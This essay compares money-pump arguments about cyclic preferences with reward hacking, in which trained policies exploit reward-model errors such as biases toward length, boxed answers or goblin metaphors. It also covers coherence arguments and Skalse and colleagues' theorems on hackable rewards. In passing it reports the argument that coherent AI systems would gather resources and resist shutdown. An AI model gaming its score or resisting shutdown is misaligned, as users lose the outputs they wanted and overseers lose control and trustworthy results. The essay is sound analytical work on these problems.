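# Money pumps and evaluator errors: two senses in which preferences can be exploited

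## Two meanings of "exploitable"

Preferences are exploitable when a person or process can turn a flaw in them into a loss. Decision theorists and AI researchers both use the word, but usually for different flaws. In decision theory, the flaw is a preference cycle, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In machine learning, it is an error in the score that an automatic judge gives to an AI system's outputs and that developers train the system to raise.

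The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates the cycle with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she likes better. She walks into a shop holding A. The dealer offers her C for A plus 10 cents, and she accepts. She then pays another 10 cents to swap C for B, and 10 more to swap B for A. She now holds the stamp she came in with and has 30 cents less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can start again.

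OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of the scoring error. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's language models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, that signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same problem without them. Because mentioning goblins was one way to raise the score, training unintentionally encouraged it.

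The goblin case has no dealer in it, and nothing in it goes round in a circle.

### Cycles and money pumps

A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, which one an agent prefers. It is transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C always prefers A to C. A cycle violates transitivity because the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but also C to A.

Cyclic preferences can seem reasonable to the person who has them. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a candidate in 1955 who can have a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because an extra $500 doesn't make up for a step down in rank, but prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 makes up for two steps down. A corrupt dean charges $20 a swap, and after three swaps the candidate is back to the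 original offer and has lost $60.

The dean and the stamp dealer are both running a money pump, which is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. We can say the collector is worse off without judging whether stamp A is a good stamp, because she herself would rather have A and her 30 cents than A alone, and she could have kept both by not trading.

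Money pumps are the best-known example of a coherence argument, an argument that an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility will choose strategies that are worse by its own standard. A money pump works only if the agent will pay something for every swap it prefers, whatever it has already paid, and philosophers dispute whether an agent that foresaw the whole sequence would accept the swaps.

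### Where a reward model's score comes from

An evaluator is whatever judges the options, such as a person, a suite of software tests, or another AI system. The most important evaluator here is a reward model, a trained network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use these scores to train another model or to select among its outputs.

People find it hard to write down what makes a response good, and much easier to say which of two responses is better. So developers collect comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. To turn many such picks into scores, developers typically use the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, goes back to work by Zermelo in 1929 and got its formal statement from Bradley and Terry in 1952. It assumes that each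 response *y* has a score *r*(*y*), and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

P(a person picks *y*₁ over *y*₀) = σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₀)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

If the gap between the two scores is 0, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that 73% of people pick the higher-scoring response if the gap is 1, and 88% if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made, by maximizing the average of log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over the labelled pairs.

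The reward model's preferences are transitive by construction. Whatever data it is trained on, if *r*(A) is greater than *r*(B) and *r*(B) is greater than *r*(C), then *r*(A) is greater than *r*(C). Suppose that 70% of people pick A over B, 70% pick B over C, and 70% pick C over A. The reward model cannot represent this cycle, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

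Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that a score can reproduce the comparisons exactly if and only if the log-odds of the choices sum to zero around every closed loop of options. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of picking one option and the chance of picking the other. Real votes fail this test by a small margin. In 15,001 human votes between 32 language models on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%.

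*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that reward models that add up several scores are still transitive, because they rank responses by a single total. But a judge that compares two responses directly and picks the better one can have cyclic preferences, and the proof below doesn't cover it.

### Why nobody can pump a fixed score

Let *s*(X) be the score of option X, and suppose an agent accepts a swap only if the swap raises the score. A trader leads it round a loop, from X₀ to X₁ and so on up to Xₙ₋₁ and then back to X₀. Add up the gains:

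[*s*(X₁) − *s*(X₀)] + [*s*(X₂) − *s*(X₁)] + … + [*s*(X₀) − *s*(Xₙ₋₁)] = 0.

When we add up the changes in score around the loop, every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero. If every step were a gain, the sum would be positive. So at least one step isn't a gain, the agent refuses it, and the trader never completes the loop. Fees make this harder for the trader, since each step would then have to gain more than the fee.

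If the collector scores A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1, accepting the dealer's opening offer of C for A would lower her score by 2 points, so she refuses and keeps her stamp and her money. The proof requires the scores to stay the same throughout the cycle of trades. If someone changes them between trades, the terms no longer cancel.

This fully answers the money pump, but the condition is very easy to meet. The proof assumes only that *s* assigns each option a fixed number, so even a score that counted goblins would pass.

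### How a score with no cycles still goes wrong

A policy is the rule by which a system produces its outputs. For a language model, it is the probability of each response given a prompt. An optimizer is any process that searches for policies or outputs with higher scores. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) assume only that this search tends to increase the score, not that it finds the maximum. Examples of optimizers include reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, which draws *n* candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Optimization pressure is how hard the process maximizes the score. In best-of-*n*, a larger *n* means more pressure.

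The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer raises, and the true reward is the standard by which the users want to judge the outcomes. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives in this sense. An inversion is a pair of options or policies that the proxy reward and the true reward rank in opposite orders. An upward error is a case in which the proxy reward rates an option higher than the true reward does. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail to serve it.

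Inversions don't require careless raters. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The difference between B and C is obvious, while A's advantages are easy to miss. With one choice of numbers that fits the example, 60% of people pick A over B, 60% pick A over C, and 88% pick B over C. Every majority is right, and the majorities contain no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the fit orders the options by total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times, because B beats C so heavily. No trader can pump the resulting score, but an optimizer that picks the option with the highest score will always pick B, even though A is better.

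When the outputs are answers to problems, researchers can easily measure the damage because they can check the true reward directly. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines a frozen critic, a scoring network whose weights no longer change, that gives longer responses lower scores even when they are equally correct. A policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. Its reward exceeded its true accuracy by 0.19 at first and later by 0.70, while its validation result had fallen 17 points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230.

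The more familiar bias is in the opposite direction, toward longer responses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats writing style, above all length, as what policies most commonly exploit. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a training run against a reward model in which Qwen3-8B's average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word pieces). Chat quality also improved substantially, so some of the extra reward reflected real improvement, which is part of why these errors are hard to spot.

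The table compares the money pump with reward hacking against a fixed score.

| | Money pump | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is defective? | The agent's preferences, which contain a cycle | The score, which rates some options higher than the true reward does |
| Who acts on the defect? | A trader who offers swaps for a fee | An optimizer that searches for high scores, with or without anyone's bad intent |
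| By whose standard is there a loss? | The agent's own | The users'; measured by the score, there is a gain |
| What property would rule it out? | Preferences with no cycles | No inversions among the options or policies that the optimizer can reach |

The standards of loss are the row I'd look at if the two failures still seem similar.

Game theory uses "exploitable" in a third sense, for a strategy that an opponent can beat.

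### What "fixing a ranking" can mean

Someone who proposes to fix a reward model's ranking might mean removing cycles, raising its accuracy on test pairs, or correcting known errors.

Removing cycles makes sense for a judge that compares responses two at a time. A reward model that gives each response a single score has no cycles to remove. Fitting a score to cyclic comparisons removes the cycles, but it doesn't reliably rank the right option first, and it leaves every bias that the raters share. If all the raters overrate long answers, their preferences can be transitive and the score will still overrate long answers.

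**Raising accuracy on test pairs** means ranking the better response higher in more of a benchmark's pairs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that score 95% or more on a popular benchmark, RewardBench. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct response always had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats but left the mathematics unchanged, a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, which shows that some of its accuracy had depended on the format. An optimizer isn't limited to responses that resemble the test pairs, so training with such a reward model can end up heavily rewarding the use of boxes.

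A further problem with relying on rankings would remain even if the test covered every pair of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies. In the usual training set-up, a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The best policy then multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and β = 1, a score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% of their combined probability, while a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%, even though the ranking is the same.

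OpenAI **corrected a known error** when its models kept mentioning goblins. It removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same tendency to mention goblins, so OpenAI also added an instruction against them in its coding tool.

Correcting one error doesn't stop the optimizer from exploiting any others that nobody has found. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model and added a penalty for length. The responses got shorter. They also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, which didn't happen in the runs with no penalty. *Unlocking the Critic* reports a more direct reversal. The policy shortened its responses by 35% with no correction for the critic's bias against length, but with the full correction it lengthened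 them by 34%, up to the limit that training allowed.

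## What arguments from sequences of trades show

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Some AI researchers use them to support the prediction that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximized expected utility. Each argument relies on a loss, so its relevance to an evaluator's badly wrong score depends on who bears that loss.

### The dean's offers, one at a time

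In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the candidate walks into the dean's office with contract A and pays $20 for each swap.

| Swap | Why the candidate accepts | Contract now held | Paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | A: full professor, $5,000 | $0 |
| A for C | $1,000 more makes up for two steps down in rank | C: assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| C for B | One step up in rank is worth more than $500 | B: associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
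| B for A | One step up in rank is worth more than $500 | A: full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

Nothing has gone wrong after the first swap, since the candidate has paid $20 for a contract they prefer. After the second they hold B, which they like less than A but which has a higher salary. The loss is indisputable only after the third swap, when the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, which is not an improvement in any respect. Gustafsson calls such an option a souring of A, meaning that it is just like A except that it is certainly worse in some dimension that the agent cares about. We write A⁻ for this option.

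The argument that these preferences are irrational needs five premises:

1. The candidate's preferences stay the same throughout. Someone who pays to act on a change of mind hasn't made a mistake.
2. Whenever the candidate prefers one contract to another, there is some fee, perhaps a tiny one, that they would pay to swap. Otherwise they could escape by never paying for anything.
3. Getting A back counts as a return to A.
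4. The candidate knows the whole series of offers in advance.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.

### An agent that looks ahead

The fourth premise is a problem for the dean. A candidate who knows which offers are coming can reason backward from the last one (backward induction). At the third offer, they would give up B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with A and $60 less, while refusing it would leave them with C. They prefer C, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer would then leave them with C, which they prefer to A, their original contract, even after paying $20. The candidate therefore accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C.

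Gustafsson accepts that a candidate with foresight can avoid this version of the pump, and responds by putting the payment first. Suppose the dean first asks the candidate for $20 to go away. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B for A at no charge. If the candidate refuses that too, the dean will offer C for A, also at no charge, and then stop.

At the last offer, the candidate would take C. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the opening demand a choice between A⁻ and B. The candidate prefers A to B by enough to cover the fee, so they pay $20 to keep a contract they already had. Refusing all three offers would have left them with A for free, but they can't rely on themselves to refuse the last one, because they will want C at that point.

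Backward induction normally assumes that the agent would choose rationally at every later point, including points it could reach only by having already chosen irrationally, and it isn't obvious why anyone should trust themselves that far. The upfront version avoids this problem because the recommended first choice ends the game. Suppose the candidate could reach the last offer without making a mistake. They would then take C, so refusing B just before was a mistake after all. The same reasoning one step back shows that refusing to pay the dean was also a mistake. The proof therefore never assumes that the candidate would choose rationally after a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer version, for an agent whose preferences stay the same when a small sum is added to every option, in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000 to keep A.

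Some philosophers think the candidate could resolve to refuse every offer, which they call resolute choice. But a candidate who sticks to this plan at the last offer turns down C despite preferring it, all things considered, to A. If the resolution has instead changed what they prefer, they have escaped the dean by giving up their cyclic preferences, which is what they should do according to the argument. Gustafsson's point seems right about the first case but a little hasty about the second, since someone can temporarily give up a preference without admitting that it was irrational.

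### Round trips that aren't losses

The third premise is harder to defend. People pay to go to Paris and pay again to come home, and no one thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted the trip. An agent can likewise care about the whole history of what happens, and holding three contracts in turn is a different history from making no trades.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that seems to have cyclic preferences but may not. The agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It might prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Those preferences contain no cycle, and the agent got what it wanted each time.

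If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, every apparent cycle disappears in this way, and no sequence of choices could count as irrational. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. A candidate who preferred B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A" would care about an opportunity that had already gone, and Gustafsson holds that caring about a sunk cost for its own sake is irrational. He acknowledges that this rule goes beyond a purely formal theory, because it restricts what an agent may want as well as how its wants fit together.

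For many ordinary cases we don't need anything so strong. Suppose all three contracts start on the same day next September, and the candidate cares only about which one they hold that day and how much money they have. They still have preferences over histories, but they are indifferent between histories that differ only in what happens in the dean's office in May. If their preferences about September form a cycle, the dean can still take their money. The objection shows that diagnosing a cycle requires knowing what the agent cares about, as well as which swaps they make.

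### Losses that never happen

Deans like this one are rare. The candidate could have cyclic preferences all their life and never lose a dollar.

Gustafsson says that the possible loss in a money pump is a sign that something is wrong with cyclic preferences, and that the argument doesn't aim to show they are likely to have bad effects. In his view, whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whether it is lucky enough to avoid someone who would exploit it. His principle is that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation.

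He is also strict about which losses count as signs of irrationality. Suppose an agent faces an endless series of offers. Each adds money to what it has, but if it accepts them all, it must give everything back and pay a penalty. An agent with perfectly sensible preferences has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it could have had more. So the sign of irrationality is paying for what you could have kept, not merely missing out on a sure gain.

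This is coherent as a claim about rationality, but it is less useful for predicting what machines will do, because a loss that never happens doesn't put pressure on anyone to fix anything.

### From irrational to unlikely

The prediction comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's writing in 2007 and 2008 on systems that modify themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it from 2015 onward, and Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, states it precisely.

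The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ), summed over the possible states of the world *s*.

Here Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in state *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. If utility were money in pounds, a bet that wins £10 if a fair coin lands heads and loses £4 if it lands tails would have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.

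An agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility, for some utility function, if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity, in its full form, covers indifference as well as preference. It requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of a third option C is mixed into both. Continuity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers a gamble between A and C to B if the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B to the gamble if that chance is low enough.

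The argument about AI systems adds two claims. The first is that an agent that breaks any of the axioms is open to a money pump. The second is that highly capable AI systems won't be open to money pumps, because people, market competition and other AI systems will all push them towards competence. If both claims are true, such systems will act as expected-utility maximizers. Authors who make this argument usually add that such a system will gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

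Bales thinks that both claims are false, or at least that nobody has supported them. The first fails for the continuity axiom. Take someone who prefers A to B and B to C but won't accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. A trader can get this person to pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of C, another to avoid a one-in-a-million chance, and so on for ever smaller chances. The payments are odd, but the agent gets something for each one, so there is no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson also describes his argument for continuity as only almost a money pump. Bales gives this failure little weight, because someone could drop the axiom or simply assume it and still have a useful model of an agent.

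### The dispute over completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a broader objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often claimed that theorems show an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies, roughly those that do worse than some available alternative. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited proves this. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, starts from the four axioms and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

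The case for the axioms therefore depends on the separate money-pump arguments for them, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. But you may well still have no preference, in which case you have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

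A trader could try to exploit the gap. You hold the egg, and he offers you the album for it. You don't prefer either, so you might accept. He then offers you the egg minus a dollar for the album. You have no preference between those either, so you might accept again and end up with the egg and a dollar less. But your preferences don't require you to accept either trade. You can also follow a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, once you had given up the egg, you would refuse the egg minus a dollar because you like it less. Thornley proves that an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences can always follow this policy without acting against any of its preferences.

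One commenter called the title of Thornley's essay straightforwardly wrong and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of getting a Dutch-book argument. Another offered a theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent names a price for every move between states of the world, and no loop of moves takes money from it overall. Then if it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand money to go from C back to A. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent must maximize expected utility. It also assumes that the agent has a price for every move, and an agent with a preferential gap doesn't.

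Gustafsson had discussed a policy close to Thornley's the year before. He objects that the agent doesn't prefer sticking to the plan at the last trade, so it's hard to see why dropping the plan would be irrational. Bales also suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI system's behavior, though he doesn't defend this view at length.

Gustafsson's reply may work for the question of what rationality requires, but it is much weaker as a reply about machines, where Thornley's prediction is more plausible. A developer could build Thornley's policy into a system, or training could produce it, and the system would then avoid the loss whether or not doing otherwise would be irrational.

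### Would a capable system bother?

Even if money pumps supported all four axioms, protecting a system against them would still have to be worthwhile. Bales doubts that the benefits of full protection outweigh the drawbacks.

Company boards face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are cyclic although no member's are. Boards still vote this way, presumably because almost nobody exploits them as money pumps or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

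A money pump is also hard to arrange. The trader has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the goods to trade, which could include a rare mineral. Protecting against pumps takes effort that could go into other things, such as understanding financial markets, and checking every preference against every other takes an enormous amount of computation. Another problem arises when an AI system designs its own successor. If the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it has to remove one of those preferences to make the successor's preferences transitive. Suppose it removes the preference for C over A. The successor may then pay to swap C for A, which is a worse outcome by the designer's own preferences.

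Bales ends up with the weaker prediction that competition and training will push systems some way toward expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that they often meet and where somebody might exploit them. That seems about right. It's close to a view that Bales attributes to Yudkowsky, that a system may look coherent in its dealings with humans because it has removed the flaws that humans could find.

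### Whether coherence tells us anything about behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 to a different step, the inference from maximizing expected utility to pursuing goals in a sense that should worry us. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so knowing that a system maximizes one doesn't rule out any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. If twitching exactly as it does in each situation has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, the creature is a perfect maximizer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out the same reasoning step by step, and Bales makes the point with his apple, banana and carrot.

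Grace replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. Grace also argues that inventing a utility function to fit a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system is coherent, because coherence also depends on what the system actually wants.

She imagines an assistant program that signs you up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades you to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you got for $5. The program might just like agreeing to things. But if it wants you to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money, and it weighs these wants differently from one choice to the next, then it is giving away money that it wants you to keep, so both the program and its makers have a reason to change it.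 A rival product without the flaw would also have an advantage.

Grace guesses that a system that becomes more coherent usually ends up close to where it started, only less conflicted. If it used to trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a fixed rate of twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of twitches. She expects the change to make systems more goal-directed on average, because a system gets more done once it stops working against itself. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans still have incoherent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years.

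*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* answers Shah differently, by fixing in advance what the utilities are about. A system moves from state to state over a series of steps, and only the final state has any value. Suppose the system can reach every state from every other one but always stays where it is. If staying in A and staying in B are both optimal, each must be at least as good as the other, so they are equally good. The same holds for every pair, so the behaviour is optimal only if all final states are equally good. The theorem generalizes this by showing that the policies that are optimal only in that case are exactly those whose choices contradict one another in a chain connecting all the final states. The proof does not involve a trader, and it gives real content to the claim that a system "maximizes some utility function".

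The theorem also assumes that the system always knows which state it is in. A critic in the comments pointed out that it starts from utilities over outcomes, which other coherence arguments try to derive. Thornley's gaps also matter here. A system that stays in its current state because it has no preference between the states hasn't given up anything it prefers, even though its choices are inconsistent by the theorem's standard.

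Grace and the toy theorem together show that coherence isn't an empty idea, but they don't establish which utility function a coherent system would have.

### Whose loss counts

In each of these arguments, the standard for judging choices is the agent's own. As Thornley explains, writers in this debate call a strategy dominated if it is worse than some alternative in a respect "that the agent cares about" and better in none. Gustafsson's definition of souring also refers to what the agent cares about. Grace's gym program goes wrong because it wastes money that it prefers you to have. The toy theorem concerns only whether a policy is optimal by some set of values other than complete indifference.

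So an agent can pass all of these tests while maximizing a utility function that is badly wrong by anyone else's standard. Take a system that answers questions and whose utility is the number of words in its answer. A correct answer of 200 words gets 200 and a rambling, mistaken one of 2,000 words gets 2,000, so the system will give the mistaken answer every time. An even chance of the long answer or no answer gets 1,000. The system can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive because it ranks options by a number. They also satisfy independence and continuity because it ranks gambles by their average utility. The dean can't pump it, and neither foresight nor asking for his money first will help him. The system also has no internal conflict for Grace's pressures to act on.

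An agent can satisfy all four axioms however bad its utility function is. Let V be the true reward, and suppose that an agent that maximizes the expected value of V satisfies the axioms. Then an agent that maximizes the expected value of −V satisfies them too, because they require only that the agent rank gambles by the average of some utility function, and −V is a utility function. This second agent does whatever its users would like least, yet it never pursues a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated only if some alternative does better in a respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Such an alternative would have a higher expected value of −V, so the agent would have chosen it.

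Coherence arguments apply to the first sense of exploitable, a fault in how an agent's preferences fit together, but not to the second, a score that overrates bad outputs. The proof that nobody can pump a fixed score already suggests this, because it holds for any score, including an inaccurate one.

Gustafsson's fourth premise supports the same conclusion. It says that the exploiter may not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, because losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. A policy that exploits a reward model's errors succeeds because the reward model fails to detect something about the output, such as that a confident paragraph is false. Bales notes that people don't typically exploit others through the formal structure of their victims' preferences. Some use economic power or threats, and others use the victim's ignorance, as when fraudsters give people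 false information or skilled investors profit from those who understand the market less well. An agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still be exploited in any of these ways.

### Could an agent count its own scoring errors as losses?

One could reply that coherence arguments might cover evaluator errors after all. A sensible agent may care about good answers and use the score only as evidence of which answers are good. If so, the agent does badly by its own standard when the score misleads it.

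The reply must first assume that the agent's utility function is the true reward and not the score. No coherence argument supports this assumption, because the word-counting system is just as coherent as one that prefers correct answers.

Suppose we grant it, and that the agent cares only about whether its answer is correct, which is worth 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. It has a long answer that it thinks is 80% likely to be correct and a short one that it thinks is 60% likely, so it picks the long one. If long answers like this are in fact correct only 30% of the time, the agent has done badly by its own standard. But it has been consistent, because its beliefs obey the laws of probability and it chose the option with the higher expected utility. To fault the agent, we need a second premise, that its beliefs are accurate, or at least that it had evidence it should have used. Bales remarks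 that predictions about AI require assumptions about a system's probabilities as well as its utilities, and suggests that one might argue that systems will be fairly well calibrated, meaning that what they think is 80% likely happens about 80% of the time. That argument would be about learning and evidence, and a money pump wouldn't support it.

With the first premise in place, though, coherence does give the agent a reason to look for its own mistakes. Say that it can check the long answer at a cost of 0.05, and that whether the short answer is correct has nothing to do with whether the long one is. By its own estimate, the check will confirm the long answer 80% of the time, and otherwise it can fall back on the short one. Its expected utility with the check is

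0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.87,

against 0.8 without it. An agent that skipped the check would be giving up something it cares about, by its own figures. The word-counting system, offered the same check at any price, would turn it down. It already knows how long the answer is.

A reward model doesn't fit the role of the agent in this story very well, because it returns a number and has no further stake in whether the answer was correct. The developers and users do have a stake, and Grace suggests in a footnote how to include them. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system then buys you one for $15, the two of you together could have done better. If we likewise treat the developers and their system as a single agent, a scoring error can become an ordinary inconsistency, in which one part of the agent spends resources to produce something the other part would spend resources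 to avoid.

This is a good reason for developers to correct the errors they notice, but it also assumes that their own judgments of the outputs differ from the score. If they overrate long answers just as the reward model does, their judgments match its scores on every comparison, and the combined agent is coherent but still overrates long answers.

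## Theorems on scores that rank policies the wrong way round

Skalse and colleagues asked how much a score must disagree with the true reward before raising the score can lower the true reward. They found that almost any disagreement is enough for most sets of policies a developer would care about.

Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the total reward we expect policy π to earn under two reward functions, *R*₁ and *R*₂. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

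*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains an inversion, which is a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie is not an inversion, so one reward function may treat two policies as equal while the other ranks one higher.

Both orderings are transitive, so the error is a disagreement between them rather than an inconsistency within either one. The stamp collector could find her cycle by reading through a list of her own preferences, but a developer with a complete list of a reward model's rankings would find the error only by comparing it with what users want.

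### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and a policy's reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the owner asks for only the attic and bedroom, the proxy reward is [1, 1, 0]. If the owner asks for only the attic, it is [1, 0, 0].

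| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, by 1 to 0, while the true reward ranks them the other way, by 2 to 1.

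The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. If it ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set leads by at least 1 on the attic and bedroom combined. The kitchen is worth only 1, so including it in the lower-ranked set can at most make the two totals equal.

Ignoring differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], a robot that counts every room as 1 makes no inversions. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot makes one. It ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, by 2 to 1, although together they are worth only 2.5. Roughly, leaving things out is safe as long as everything left out matters no more, taken together, than any single thing kept in.

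### What happens when the robot can randomize

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only because each of the eight policies either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Consider these two policies:

- Clean the attic 99% of the time, and always clean the bedroom and kitchen. The proxy reward is 1.99 and the true reward is 2.99.
- Always clean the attic and bedroom, and never clean the kitchen. The proxy reward is 2 and the true reward is 2.

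An optimizer that moves from the first policy to the second gains 0.01 in proxy reward and loses 0.99 in true reward. Both policies get very close to the highest possible proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value. Their first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, an unhackable pair of nontrivial reward functions must rank all the policies in the same order.

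The proof uses visit counts. A policy's visit count *F*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times that it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times counting for less. The policy's value is then

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) · *F*(*s*, *a*), summed over all states and actions.

A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, because the rewards are weights in a sum. If we plot each policy as a point on a map, with its visit counts as coordinates, policies of equal value lie along a contour line. Because value is linear, the contour lines are straight and parallel.

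We can draw a contour line of each reward function through any policy inside the open set. If the two lines cross, they divide the surrounding area into four wedges, and in two of these one reward goes up while the other goes down. The open set includes nearby policies in every direction, so some of them lie in those two wedges, and each of these forms an inversion with the original policy. To avoid inversions, the two lines must therefore coincide. Since each function's contours are straight and parallel, the two functions then have the same contours everywhere. This step relies on linearity, because curved contours could coincide in one place and separate elsewhere. The two functions must also rise in the same direction, or every pair of policies with different values would be an inversion.

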